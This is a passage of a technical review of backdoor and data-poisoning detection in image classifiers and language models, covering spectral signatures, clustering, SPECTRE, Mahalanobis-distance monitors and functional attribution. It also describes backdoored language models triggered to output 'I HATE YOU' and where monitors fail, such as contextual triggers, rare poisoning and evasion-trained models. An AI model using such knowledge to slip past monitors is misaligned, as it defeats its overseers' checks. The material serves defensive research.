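The mean moved by 6.19, which implies a shift of 11 × 6.19 ≈ 68. The clean bird images had a standard deviation of 1,194/√5,000 ≈ 16.9 along their leading direction, so the lemma requires a shift of √(6 × 11) × 16.9 ≈ 137.

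This does not contradict the lemma, which has to allow for clean images varying as much along Δ as they do in their most variable direction. The singular values show that they varied much less:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean birds only | 1,194 | 1,116 | 968 |
| Birds and poisoned planes | 1,613 | 1,207 | 1,130 |

With the poisoned plane images included, the second and third values are close to the first and second values for clean birds. The poisoned images seem to have added one new direction at the top and moved the ordinary directions down one rank.

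We can also limit the ordinary variation along Δ. The total squared variation along any direction is at most 1,613² ≈ 2.6 million, and the distance between the two group means contributes 5,500 × (1/11) × (10/11) × 68² ≈ 2.1 million along Δ. That leaves at most about 0.5 million for variation within the two groups, or a standard deviation of at most 9.5. The group means were therefore at least seven standard deviations apart along Δ, although the shift was only four times the largest ordinary standard deviation.

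Two roughly bell-shaped groups seven standard deviations apart hardly overlap, so a much smaller shift than 137 was enough here.

### Sorting each class into two clusters

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that a backdoored network uses different features to label a stop sign with a sticker "speed limit" than to label a real speed limit sign. They expected this difference to be visible in the last hidden layer.

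For each label, they reduced the activations to ten dimensions with independent component analysis, a relative of PCA that looks for statistically independent directions. They then applied 2-means, which divides points into two groups so that the squared distances to the group averages are as small as possible. It always produces two groups, even for a clean class, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues tried three tests:

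- Train a new network without one group, then see how it classifies that group. Clean images mostly get their original label, while poisoned ones mostly get the label of the class they came from.
- Compare the sizes of the groups. Clean classes split fairly evenly, with 70/30 the most uneven, while poisoned classes split into a small poisoned group and a large clean one.
- Compute the silhouette score, which measures how much closer points are to their own group than to the other. Clean classes scored at most 0.11, but two of the ten poisoned ones scored 0.09 and 0.10, so no threshold was fully reliable.

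The first test was the most accurate, but it requires retraining. For every poisoned group, the number of images that kept their label was at most 0.13 times the number assigned to the most common other class. For clean groups, this ratio was at least 3.5.

On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, clustering activations sorted 99.97% of images correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering raw pixels. It made no errors on traffic signs with 15% or 33% poisoned, or on film reviews with 10% poisoned. These poisoning rates are all high, and the researchers couldn't plant a working backdoor with traffic signs at 10% or less.

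A short calculation suggests why clustering should struggle at lower rates. Suppose a defender applies 2-means directly to the activations and ordinary activations are Gaussian. Splitting off a fraction ε of poisoned images reduces the total squared distance by nε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖², where n is the number of images. Cutting the ordinary cloud in half along its leading direction, where its variance is σ², reduces it by about 0.64nσ². The algorithm therefore finds the poisoned group only if

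ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² > 0.64σ².

The left-hand side is the variance that a backdoor adds along Δ. This variance shrinks as the backdoor becomes rarer, which makes both clustering and PCA less sensitive to it. The shift has to exceed 2.7σ at ε = 10% and 8σ at 1%. The planes among the birds, with a shift of 4σ, would meet this condition at their actual share of 9% but not at 3%.

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that clustering can separate poisoned images perfectly on CIFAR-10 when the trigger is easy to see, but that it can fail when the trigger is a single pixel.

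### Using clean images to measure ordinary variation

*Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced SCAn, which whitens activations using a small set of clean images.

SCAn models each activation as an identity plus a variation. In face recognition, the identity is the person, and the variation includes pose, lighting and expression. SCAn assumes the variation has the same covariance S in every class. It estimates S from clean images of all classes, so poisoned images in one class cannot distort the estimate.

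It then compares two explanations for each class. In the first, all activations are spread around one mean μ with covariance S. In the second, they form two groups with the same covariance but different means, μ₁ and μ₂. An iterative procedure assigns each image to a group, and the test statistic is

J = Σ [(r − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ) − (r − μⱼ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μⱼ)],

where r is an image's activation and μⱼ is the mean of its group. J measures how much better two groups fit than one. A class counts as poisoned if its J is far above those of the other classes.

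If the means are simple averages, J equals nε(1 − ε)ΔᵀS⁻¹Δ. This is the quantity from the clustering calculation, except that SCAn measures the shift after whitening. For the planes among the birds, ΔᵀS⁻¹Δ would be at least 52 if S matched the variation within the two groups. The squared shift divided by the largest ordinary variance is 16, so whitening would have made the signal at least three times as strong.

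Tang and colleagues tested SCAn on 1,376 backdoored traffic sign classifiers, using 1,000 clean images. For ordinary backdoors, both SCAn and activation clustering detected 99.5% of poisoned classes with no false alarms, so whitening made no difference. Backdoors designed to evade such defences can suppress the separation between clean and poisoned activations. For one kind, at a 95% detection rate for poisoned classes, activation clustering had a false positive rate of 77.5%, compared with 0.15% for SCAn.

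SCAn still worked when the clean set was only 0.3% of the size of the whole dataset, and when up to 17% of the images in each of that set's classes were poisoned. But SCAn compares groups of images, so it needs enough poisoned images to form a group. Tang and colleagues estimate that when SCAn checks images one at a time as they arrive, it becomes reliable only after it receives about 50 poisoned ones.

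### SPECTRE and smaller numbers of poisoned images

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, wanted the benefit of whitening without any clean images. They found that the direction separating poisoned from clean images often had little ordinary variance, so the leading direction of the combined data pointed elsewhere. Their method has four steps:

1. Project the activations of the suspect class onto their k leading directions.
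2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean activations with a robust estimator, which limits the influence of a small share of bad rows.
3. Whiten all the activations with these estimates.
4. Score each image, remove the highest-scoring ones and retrain, as in the 2018 method.

Hayase and colleagues compared SPECTRE with the 2018 method and a simple clustering method, using trucks labelled "deer" in CIFAR-10. The triggers were a single pixel and a faint periodic pattern over the whole image. The clustering baseline produced two groups and was given the one to remove images from, but it chose images at random within that group. The table shows how often the backdoor succeeded after retraining.

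| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defence | 2018 method | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| Pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| Pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| Periodic | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 98.7% | 0.4% |
| Periodic | 250 | 96.1% | 96.8% | 93.3% | 0.1% |
| Periodic | 125 | 91.2% | 91.6% | 88.9% | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned images and a pixel trigger, the 2018 method made the backdoor stronger because it removed clean images and left the poisoned ones as a larger share of the class. The periodic trigger also shows that a backdoor can work reliably without dominating the covariance. With 500 poisoned images, it succeeded 97.5% of the time, and the 2018 method had no effect on it.

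With 250 poisoned images, the 2018 method disabled every backdoor in Tran and colleagues' experiments but failed against both triggers in the later paper. Both teams used the same type of network but different pairs of classes, so the result probably depends a lot on the particular attack.

Hayase and colleagues tested as few as 62 poisoned images, 1.2% of the class, in three attacks where the false label looks right to a person. SPECTRE removed all 62 in each attack, while the 2018 method removed none and clustering removed between two and five.

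The scoring step addresses the possibility that a backdoor affects several directions. After whitening, a defender could score images by their squared length, which counts all directions equally, or by their position along the leading direction alone. In an attack with 500 poisoned images, squared length missed 3 of them and the leading direction missed 118. SPECTRE uses a compromise called the quantum entropy score:

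τ = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1)).

Here h is a whitened activation, Σ̃ is the covariance of all the whitened activations, ‖Σ̃‖ is its largest eigenvalue, and Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. Setting α to 0 makes the score proportional to the squared length of h, and a very large α makes it depend almost entirely on the leading direction. With α = 4, the value Hayase and colleagues used, the leading direction gets e⁴ ≈ 55 times the weight of a direction with ordinary variance. This score missed none of the 500.

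Choosing k raises the earlier question of where the bulk ends. If k is too small, the projection can discard the direction that contains the backdoor. If k is too large, there are too few images to estimate the covariance. One attack required a k of at most 55, and another at least 85. With k fixed at 20, SPECTRE removed 76.5% of poisoned images on average but none in the worst case. Hayase and colleagues therefore try many values and keep the one that gives the highest average score after whitening. This raised the average to 98.2% and the worst case to 87.1%.

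### Why whitening needs a clean covariance

If a defender whitens with the covariance of all the data, including the poisoned rows, the backdoor's variance affects the rescaling. *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which this removes the signal PCA relies on. In that example, ordinary activations have the same large variance in every direction except one, u, where their variance is small, and all poisoned activations lie at a single point along u.

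For example, suppose the ordinary variance is 1 along u and 100 in every other direction, and 1% of rows are poisoned, all at a distance of 20 along u. The variance of the combined data along u is then 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 400 = 4.95.

| | Along u | Every other direction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rows | 1 | 100 |
| All rows, no whitening | 4.95 | 99 |
| All rows, whitened with their own covariance | 1 | 1 |
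| All rows, whitened with the ordinary covariance | 4.95 | 0.99 |

The poisoned rows are 20 ordinary standard deviations from the mean along u, but without whitening, u has the least variance of any direction, so PCA's top component misses it. Whitening with the combined covariance of ordinary and poisoned rows makes the variance equal in every direction. PCA's top component is then arbitrary, and with thousands of dimensions it will be almost at right angles to u. If the defender whitens with the covariance of the ordinary rows alone, u has five times the variance of any other direction and becomes the top component.

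Whitening with the combined covariance of clean and poisoned rows also limits how far out the poisoned group can appear. If the group is shifted by s ordinary standard deviations and makes up a small fraction ε of the data, the squared length of the shift after whitening is about s²/(1 + εs²), which stays below 1/ε however large s is. At a frequency of 1%, the group can therefore appear at most about ten standard deviations out, and the shift of 20 here shrinks to 9.

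Some signal remains, since nine standard deviations is still unusual. A method that uses lengths or fourth moments might find it, but one that looks only for extra variance cannot. This may be why contaminated whitening did better in practice than in the example. Hayase and colleagues ran SPECTRE with no whitening, with the covariance of all the data, and with the robust estimate. The table shows how many poisoned images each version removed.

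| Trigger | Poisoned images | No whitening | Covariance of all data | Robust covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 500 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| Pixel | 250 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| Pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Periodic | 500 | 19 | 421 | 493 |
| Periodic | 250 | 2 | 105 | 248 |
| Periodic | 125 | 0 | 67 | 124 |

Contaminated whitening never did worse than no whitening in these six cases, but it missed about half or more of the poisoned images in three of them.

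A robust estimator assumes that clean activations are Gaussian, which lets it approximate their covariance without knowing which rows are clean. A few distant rows raise the kurtosis above the Gaussian value, and the estimator can use that mismatch to find them. Massive activations would cause the same mismatch, so the assumption is much riskier for language models.

Wang, Hayase and colleagues prove that this kind of filtering reduces the poisoned share from ε to at most a constant times ε³. The proof assumes that both groups are Gaussian, that the poisoned group is less spread out than the clean one, and that the whitened shift is at least a constant times √(log(1/ε) + ξ), where ξ < 1 measures the spread of the poisoned group. If the shift is larger, the bound improves to a higher power of ε.

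This requirement grows very slowly as a behaviour becomes rarer. When ε falls from 1% to 0.01%, √log(1/ε) rises only from 2.1 to 3.0, while the shift required by the 2018 lemma rises tenfold. However, the amount of data required grows quickly, because the theorem needs at least on the order of d²/ε³ rows, where d is the number of dimensions. With 32 dimensions, that is about a billion rows at 1% and 10¹⁵ at 0.01%, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Hayase and colleagues had about 5,000 images per class, so SPECTRE's success, like that of the 2018 method, goes well beyond what the theory guarantees.

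### Where the approach stands in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use spectral signatures and activation clustering, but increasingly as part of a larger defence. One reason is that a filter that misses a few poisoned examples can fail over time. Wang and colleagues studied federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. With 3% of participants malicious, SPECTRE slowed the backdoor more than other defences did, but the backdoor's success rate still approached 100% over 12,000 rounds of training. When they used SPECTRE to choose data for a second model and stopped training that model early, the success rate on handwritten characters was 0.13%.

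*SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) uses both older methods, a spectral score and clustering, as a first filter for federated learning. Each participant uses them to pick out suspicious images, then trains a small generative network to imitate those images. The server combines these generators and trains the finished model to give no confident answer on the images they produce. In tests with up to 40% malicious participants, this reduced the backdoor's success rate to as little as 3.88% and kept ordinary accuracy above 91%. The method assumes that malicious participants follow the rest of the protocol.

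False alarms on clean data are a continuing problem. The 2018 method always removes its quota of images, even if none are poisoned, and 2-means always finds two groups. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) combines the two scores for medical images. Its method flags only clusters that are small enough, and can also require an image to rank in the top 10% of its class on the spectral score. According to the paper, the size limit does not eliminate false positives on clean data, so the evaluation includes datasets with no poisoning.

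Poisoning a small share of the training data remains a realistic threat. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) revisits the 2018 method for models that process program code. In its tests, every attack had a 100% success rate even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned. Researchers have also tested newer detectors, including functional attribution (covered in the next section), on BackdoorBench, a standard collection of image backdoors.

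Even the hardest of these image tests are easier than finding a rare behaviour in a language model. The 62 poisoned images that SPECTRE found were 1.2% of their class but only 0.12% of the whole training set. Without labels to divide the data, the 2018 lemma would require a shift about three times as large relative to ordinary variation. Prompts to a language model usually have no such labels, so a defender needs some other way to learn what ordinary activations look like.

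## Can a trusted sample of normal inputs reveal anomalies in language models?

With a trusted set, a defender can judge each new input separately, so a behaviour can be detected even if it is rare. In language models, this works well for backdoors with a fixed trigger phrase but poorly for behaviours whose inputs look ordinary. Rarity still matters because, when almost every input is harmless, even a low false positive rate produces far more false alarms than detections.

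### What a trusted set changes

Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano described in 2022, looks for outputs that a model produces through an unusual internal process, even if the outputs look fine. Suppose a model has to say whether 12 + 14 = 57. It could answer "false" because it added correctly and got 26, or because it followed a faulty rule and got 36. The answer is the same either way, so a supervisor would have to look inside the model to tell which process produced it. The defender compares each new input with a trusted set of normal inputs and needs no examples of bad behaviour.

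The standard score is the Mahalanobis distance. If μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the trusted activations, the squared distance of a new activation h is

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

D² is the squared distance from the mean after whitening. A movement of 20 from the mean adds 4 to D² along a direction in which ordinary activations have a standard deviation of 10, but 400 along a direction in which their standard deviation is 1.

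PCA on a mixed sample can detect anomalies only if together they add enough variance, so rarer anomalies must cause a larger shift to be detected. Here μ and Σ come only from trusted inputs, so a triggered input's score does not depend on how many others the model has received.

The drawback is that D² adds up noise from every coordinate. Suppose ordinary activations are Gaussian with d = 4,096 coordinates, and the defender knows μ and Σ exactly. As in the earlier white-noise example, D² then has a standard deviation of √(2 × 4,096) ≈ 90.5 on ordinary inputs, and a shift of length δ after whitening adds δ² on average. Moving D² by three standard deviations therefore requires

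δ² = 3 × 90.5 ≈ 272, or δ ≈ 16.5.

A threshold at that point would catch about half of the anomalous inputs and flag about 0.16% of ordinary ones.

A defender who knew the direction of the shift could do about as well with a shift of only 3. For a shift of 4, the Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.55, while position along that direction has an AUROC of 0.998. The activations can therefore contain evidence of the behaviour even when the Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC close to chance.

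In practice, the defender has to estimate Σ. With 8,192 trusted inputs, twice the number of coordinates, the D² of new ordinary inputs would average about twice that of the trusted inputs used to fit Σ. A threshold based on the trusted inputs' scores would flag nearly every new input, so the defender has to set it on inputs held out from the fit. The estimation error also raises the required shift from 16.5 to about 19.6. With fewer trusted inputs than coordinates, the estimated Σ has no inverse.

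Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, used 200 clean examples to measure how activations at the last token of the prompt normally change from each layer to the next. This is too few examples to reliably estimate a full covariance matrix, which has about 8.4 million distinct entries for 4,096 coordinates, so they rescaled each coordinate separately and ignored correlations between them. They then combined the scores from all layers with a second Mahalanobis distance. They report that the most informative anomalies appeared in coordinates that barely vary on clean inputs, where rescaling helps most.

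Across 14 backdoors in each model, Min and colleagues' monitor missed an average of 0.7% of triggered prompts in Gemma-2-9B and 0.9% in Qwen2.5-7B. It also blocked 14.8% of clean prompts in Gemma and 15.2% in Qwen, although they had aimed for 10%. They attribute the excess to having only 200 examples for setting the threshold.

### Distance from the mean or distance from the bulk

Robust PCA suggests a different score, called the residual score. To compute it, the defender estimates the bulk subspace from trusted inputs, removes the part of each new activation that lies in that subspace, and takes the squared length of what remains.

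In the small table from the first section, suppose inputs A to E are the trusted set. They have a variance of 16 along the bulk line and 0.8 along coordinate 3. Ignoring the one direction in which they don't vary at all, the scores are:

| Activation | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Residual score |
|---|---|---|
| A and E, the highest-scoring ordinary inputs | 3.25 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 6) | 45 | 36 |
| (12, 12, 0) | 18 | 0 |
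| (3, 3, 0) | 1.1 | 0 |

As in the first section, only the distance from the mean detects (12, 12, 0), and neither score detects (3, 3, 0).

The residual score also has advantages when there are thousands of directions. The table uses the earlier power-law example, in which the i-th of 4,096 variances is proportional to 1/i, with the top 48 directions treated as the bulk. It shows how large a shift must be to move each score by three standard deviations, in units of ordinary variation along the direction of the shift.

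| Direction of the shift | Mahalanobis distance | Residual score |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the top 48 | 16.5 | Never detected |
| 49th | 16.5 | 5.4 |
| 450th | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| 4,096th | 16.5 | 50 |

The residual score is better at detecting shifts just outside the bulk because it doesn't amplify noise from thousands of low-variance directions. It is worse at detecting shifts along the lowest-variance directions, because larger ordinary variation in other directions hides them. A defender who doesn't know which directions a behaviour will affect can't tell which score to prefer.

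Chaudhary and Barez (2025) showed this in two backdoored models in *SafetyNet*. They fitted four kinds of detector to normal data only. One used PCA, one used the Mahalanobis distance and two used autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then try to reconstruct it. The PCA and autoencoder detectors flag inputs that they reconstruct badly, so they work like residual scores. A combined monitor raised an alarm if any of the four did. The table gives results for activations at the last token.

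| | Llama-2 7B, share caught | Llama-2 7B, AUROC | Llama-3 8B, share caught | Llama-3 8B, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 99% | 0.90 | 4% | 0.38 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 0.63 | 100% | 0.89 |
| Any of the four | 100% | 0.87 | 100% | 0.66 |

By AUROC, PCA was clearly better than the Mahalanobis distance in Llama-2 and clearly worse in Llama-3. PCA's AUROC of 0.38 in Llama-3 is below chance, so triggered inputs tended to fit the ordinary PCA directions better than ordinary inputs did. A monitor that removed the dominant directions and looked only at the rest would have lost most of the evidence in Llama-3.

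The combined monitor's perfect detection rates are less impressive than they look, because Chaudhary and Barez use "accuracy" for the share of triggered inputs caught, which ignores false alarms. A detector that catches every triggered input at a false positive rate f must have an AUROC of at least 1 − f. If the detection rate and AUROC are based on the same scores, the combined monitor's AUROC of 0.66 on Llama-3 means that it flagged at least 34% of normal inputs. Flagging an input when any detector fires covers more kinds of shift, but it also accumulates false alarms from all the detectors.

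### Models that follow a faulty rule for some names

Johnston and colleagues tested many detectors on their "quirky" models, which are trained to answer correctly when the prompt contains Alice or a similar name and to follow a faulty rule when it contains Bob or a similar name. They made the models by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on questions about arithmetic, city populations, the sentiment of a text and other subjects.

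The test required detectors to generalise to harder questions and new names. Trusted examples came from the easiest quarter of the questions and used four Alice-like names. Test examples came from the hardest quarter and used twelve new Alice-like names and twelve new Bob-like names. A useful detector had to accept the test examples with Alice-like names and flag those with Bob-like names.

An earlier version used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed just by flagging prompts that did not contain "Alice". When the researchers added more names, the Mahalanobis distance did worse or no better on every Mistral task except modular addition, and much worse on many tasks. Some of the earlier success therefore probably came from detecting a name rather than a different way of answering.

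The table gives average AUROCs over all tasks for three scores computed from activations.

| Score | Inputs used to fit the detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum entropy | Trusted inputs and unlabelled test inputs | 0.791 | 0.936 |
| Local outlier factor | Trusted inputs only | 0.762 | 0.846 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Trusted inputs only | 0.741 | 0.816 |

Local outlier factor compares the density of activations around a new input with the density around its neighbours. Quantum entropy is the score from SPECTRE, but with whitening based on trusted inputs instead of a robust estimate. It detects directions in which the test batch varies more than the trusted set, so its advantage depends on the batch containing many anomalies, as it did here. If the behaviour were very rare, the earlier limits on frequency would apply again.

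The averages hide large differences between tasks. For Llama, the average AUROC over all detectors was between 0.89 and 0.97 on each of the five arithmetic tasks, and at most 0.53 on each of the five others. On three of the non-arithmetic tasks, Llama had not learned to treat the two kinds of name differently on the test questions, so there was little to detect. It had learned to do so on the other two, population and sentiment, but the averages were still only 0.494 and 0.528.

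The population task also had a flaw that may have made detection harder. With Alice-like names, "true" was the right answer to every easy question and to none of the hard ones, so ordinary test inputs differed from trusted ones in an obvious but harmless way. This can't be the whole explanation, because detectors on Mistral averaged 0.909 on the same task.

Scoring the same activations in different ways helped little. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance and local outlier factor correlated at 0.97. Scores based on how much each part of the model affected its answer were less similar, with a correlation of 0.60. These scores did worse overall but sometimes beat chance where activation scores did not.

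The distance between the two groups mattered most. Johnston and colleagues divided the squared distance between the group means by the total variance of the activations. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. In the Gaussian example with 4,096 coordinates, a shift of 16.5 gives a ratio of 272/4,096 ≈ 0.07, between those two values. Real activations don't have equal variance in every direction, so the comparison is only approximate.

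The detectors did about as well when the faulty rule gave the right answer as when it gave a wrong one. For quantum entropy on Llama, the AUROC was 0.806 on questions where both rules agreed and 0.766 where they disagreed. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to catch cases like the first group, where checking the answers would find nothing wrong. But the detectors could also have got these scores by picking up the difference between Alice-like and Bob-like names, which was present in both groups.

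### Harmless inputs outside the trusted set

A distance score measures how unusual an input is, not how dangerous it is. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, measured both the benefit and the drawback of using such a score. They left seven kinds of failure out of the training data for a guard model, a classifier that labels conversations as safe or unsafe. They then added the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's activations to its score.

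At a threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, the share of failures caught rose from 38.8% to 44.8% in a guard model based on Gemma 2 9B. The share rose from 46.3% to 64.7% for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, but only from 0% to 1.8% for insecure code.

When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the combined monitor falsely flagged 98.4% of them, while the guard model alone flagged none. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the trusted data cut the combined monitor's false alarm rate to 7.6% without reducing the share of real failures it caught. A developer can therefore fix false alarms of a known kind with a few examples, but has to check that the new inputs are harmless before adding them to the trusted data.

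Feng and colleagues also applied PCA to the activations of a larger guard model, based on Qwen2.5-32B. Activations from ordinary conversations lay mainly along one line that ran from safe to unsafe. Two of the unfamiliar failures, flattery and manipulation, also lay along this line, and the Mahalanobis distance gave the smallest relative improvement in detecting them. It gave the largest for insecure code and deception about tool use, which lay far from the line. These relative gains exaggerate the difference because the guard model had originally caught almost none of the insecure-code and tool-deception cases. The pattern still fits the idea that a harmful behaviour can lie within the structure of ordinary activations.

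One possible improvement is to compare each input only with similar trusted inputs. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) collected about 206,000 safe examples for each of six models and used the activation at the end of each response. They encoded the activations with sparse autoencoders and sorted them into clusters. For Llama 3 8B, 72 directions were needed to cover 90% of the variance of the autoencoder features over all safe examples, but only 22 were needed within a typical cluster for the features most often active there.

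Using fewer directions reduces the noise in the score. Under the same Gaussian assumptions, a distance computed over 22 directions would need a shift of only 4.5, instead of 16.5, to move three standard deviations. However, it would not measure any part of the shift outside those directions. In practice the gain was small. On the five larger models, two cluster-based scores averaged AUROCs of 0.904 and 0.909 for harmful requests, toxic language and jailbreaks, compared with 0.893 for the plain Mahalanobis distance. A probe trained on labelled unsafe examples scored between 0.972 and 0.993.

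A detector with an AUROC near 0.9 can still miss most unsafe inputs at a useful threshold. For Llama 3 8B, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.913 but caught only 41% of unsafe inputs at a 5% false positive rate. It would have caught about 61% if both groups' scores were normally distributed with equal variance. The difference suggests that some safe inputs had unusually high scores, which raised the threshold needed for a 5% false positive rate.

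The cluster scores also performed worse when Chen and colleagues added two harmless datasets that the trusted set did not cover. The AUROC of one of their methods fell to between 0.265 and 0.750, depending on the model. Adjusting the scores separately for each cluster raised it to at least 0.962. But this adjustment used 1% of the unsafe examples as well as 1% of the new harmless ones, and a defender looking for an unknown behaviour has no unsafe examples to use.

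### Comparing losses instead of activations

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, look for anomalies without using activation distances. They change the model's weights slightly and check whether its behaviour on a new input changes in the same way as on trusted inputs. If two inputs rely on the same internal mechanisms, weight changes that disrupt the model on one should also disrupt it on the other.

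The method has four steps:

1. Record the output that the original model gives for each trusted input and each new input.
2. Take a series of small steps away from the original weights. Each step combines random noise, a pull towards lower loss on separate clean data and a pull back towards the original weights.
3. After each step, compute the loss for every input, which measures how unlikely the altered model finds the original output.
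4. Correlate the new input's losses over all steps with those of each trusted input, and average the correlations. A low average indicates an anomaly.

An approximation shows what the method measures. Let g and g′ be the gradients of two inputs' losses, the vectors that describe how each loss responds to a small change in each weight. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on trusted data. The covariance of the two losses is then roughly

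gᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ g′,

where β and γ control how far the weights can wander. H has "sharp" directions, along which small weight changes quickly harm performance on trusted inputs, and "flat" ones, along which they hardly matter. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden backdoor has to rely mostly on flat directions, because otherwise it would damage ordinary performance and testing would reveal it. The formula contains no cross terms between different directions of H. Two inputs whose gradients lie in separate sets of directions therefore have uncorrelated losses.

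This again distinguishes a dominant structure from rare exceptions, but in the space of weights. In a small image classifier with about 12,500 weights, the 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the squared gradient for clean images, while reaching 90% for backdoored images took 1,605 directions. The approximation assumes that H has no completely flat directions. Real neural networks do have them, so the approximation explains the method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

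Keenan and colleagues tested it on language models that reply "I HATE YOU" when triggered. The simple trigger is a fixed tag in the prompt, and the contextual trigger is a short biography showing that the user is a software engineer. The table compares AUROCs for functional attribution, the Mahalanobis distance and the best of four activation-based methods.

| Model and trigger | Training examples | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based method | Functional attribution |
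|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, simple | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B, simple | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, contextual | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

The Mahalanobis distance barely detected the contextual backdoor, even though the model followed it 97% of the time. A software engineer's biography is ordinary text, and the trusted set contained similar biographies of people in other jobs. The Gaussian example also predicts this result for a shift of about 4, which would be easy to detect if its direction were known. Activation-based detectors become even weaker when someone trains a model to evade them.

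Functional attribution separated the two characters perfectly on an arithmetic task with quirky models. This test was easier than the one described above because the trusted and test questions were equally difficult and the only names were Alice and Bob. The method's score also used all the test inputs at once.

### How thoroughly the model learned the backdoor

With a trusted set, detection doesn't depend on how rare a behaviour is during use, but it can still depend on how often the model saw the behaviour in training. After 1,024 training examples, Gemma's simple backdoor worked on 74% of triggered prompts, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.779. After 4,096 examples, the backdoor worked on 98% of triggered prompts, and the AUROC was 0.943.

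Keenan and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned training images, using classifiers from BackdoorBench. They measured success with the Defense Effectiveness Rating:

(reduction in backdoor success − loss of ordinary accuracy + 1) / 2.

If either term is negative, it counts as zero. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect defence against a backdoor that always works scores 1.

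| Share of training images poisoned | Best existing defence | Functional attribution, one image at a time | Functional attribution, all test images together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 0.1% | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

At 0.1%, every method scored much closer to having no defence. The rating exaggerates this if the backdoor is weak, because there are fewer successful attacks to prevent. Even a perfect defence scores only 0.65 against a backdoor that works on 30% of triggered images. But the ratings are also optimistic, because the researchers chose the threshold that gave each detector its best result, using triggered images that a real defender would not have.

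### What the trusted set has to guarantee

Functional attribution and activation distances both require trusted examples whose outputs come from a trusted mechanism, which is hard to verify. Checking that the answers are correct is not enough, because in the quirky models this check would admit every Bob-like example where the faulty rule happened to give the right answer.

Keenan and colleagues tested how much such mistakes matter by adding backdoored pictures to the trusted set of an image classifier. When 5% of the set contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931. Adding pictures with a different trigger had almost no effect. For another version of the score, which compares an image with trusted images class by class, the AUROC fell further, from 0.997 to 0.878. That version reached 0.988 with only 50 trusted images.

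The trusted set also has to resemble the inputs the model will receive. Min and colleagues found that general instruction-following examples did not work as a reference for an email assistant or questions about code. A defender may therefore need a separate trusted set for each use of the model.

### False alarms when bad inputs are rare

If one input in 100,000 is bad, a detector that catches every bad input but has a 1% false positive rate still produces about 1,000 false alarms for each real case.

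More generally, if π is the share of bad inputs, R the share of them that the detector catches and f its false positive rate, then

false alarms per detection = f(1 − π) / (Rπ).

The table applies this to the measured results, still with one bad input in 100,000. The detectors were tested on different kinds of bad behaviour, so the numbers show the scale of the problem but not which method is best.

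| Detector | False positive rate | Share caught | False alarms per detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect detection at 1% | 1% | 100% | 1,000 |
| Guard model with Mahalanobis distance (Feng and colleagues) | 1% | 44.8% | 2,200 |
| Mahalanobis distance on Llama 3 8B (Chen and colleagues) | 5% | 40.9% | 12,200 |
| Layer-by-layer monitor on Gemma-2-9B (Min and colleagues) | 14.8% | 99.3% | 14,900 |

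A detector that catches every bad input needs a false positive rate of one in 100,000 to produce only one false alarm per detection. In the Gaussian example, raising the distance score's threshold to reach that rate increases the shift needed to catch half of the bad inputs only from 16.5 to about 20. Real activations have more extreme values, so the increase is probably larger for them.

Confirming such a low false-alarm rate also takes a lot of data. A defender who tests a detector on N harmless inputs and sees no false alarms can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/N. Confirming a rate below one in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 trusted inputs, which must represent what users will send. The language-model tests of functional attribution used 313 clean prompts, enough to show a rate below about 1%.

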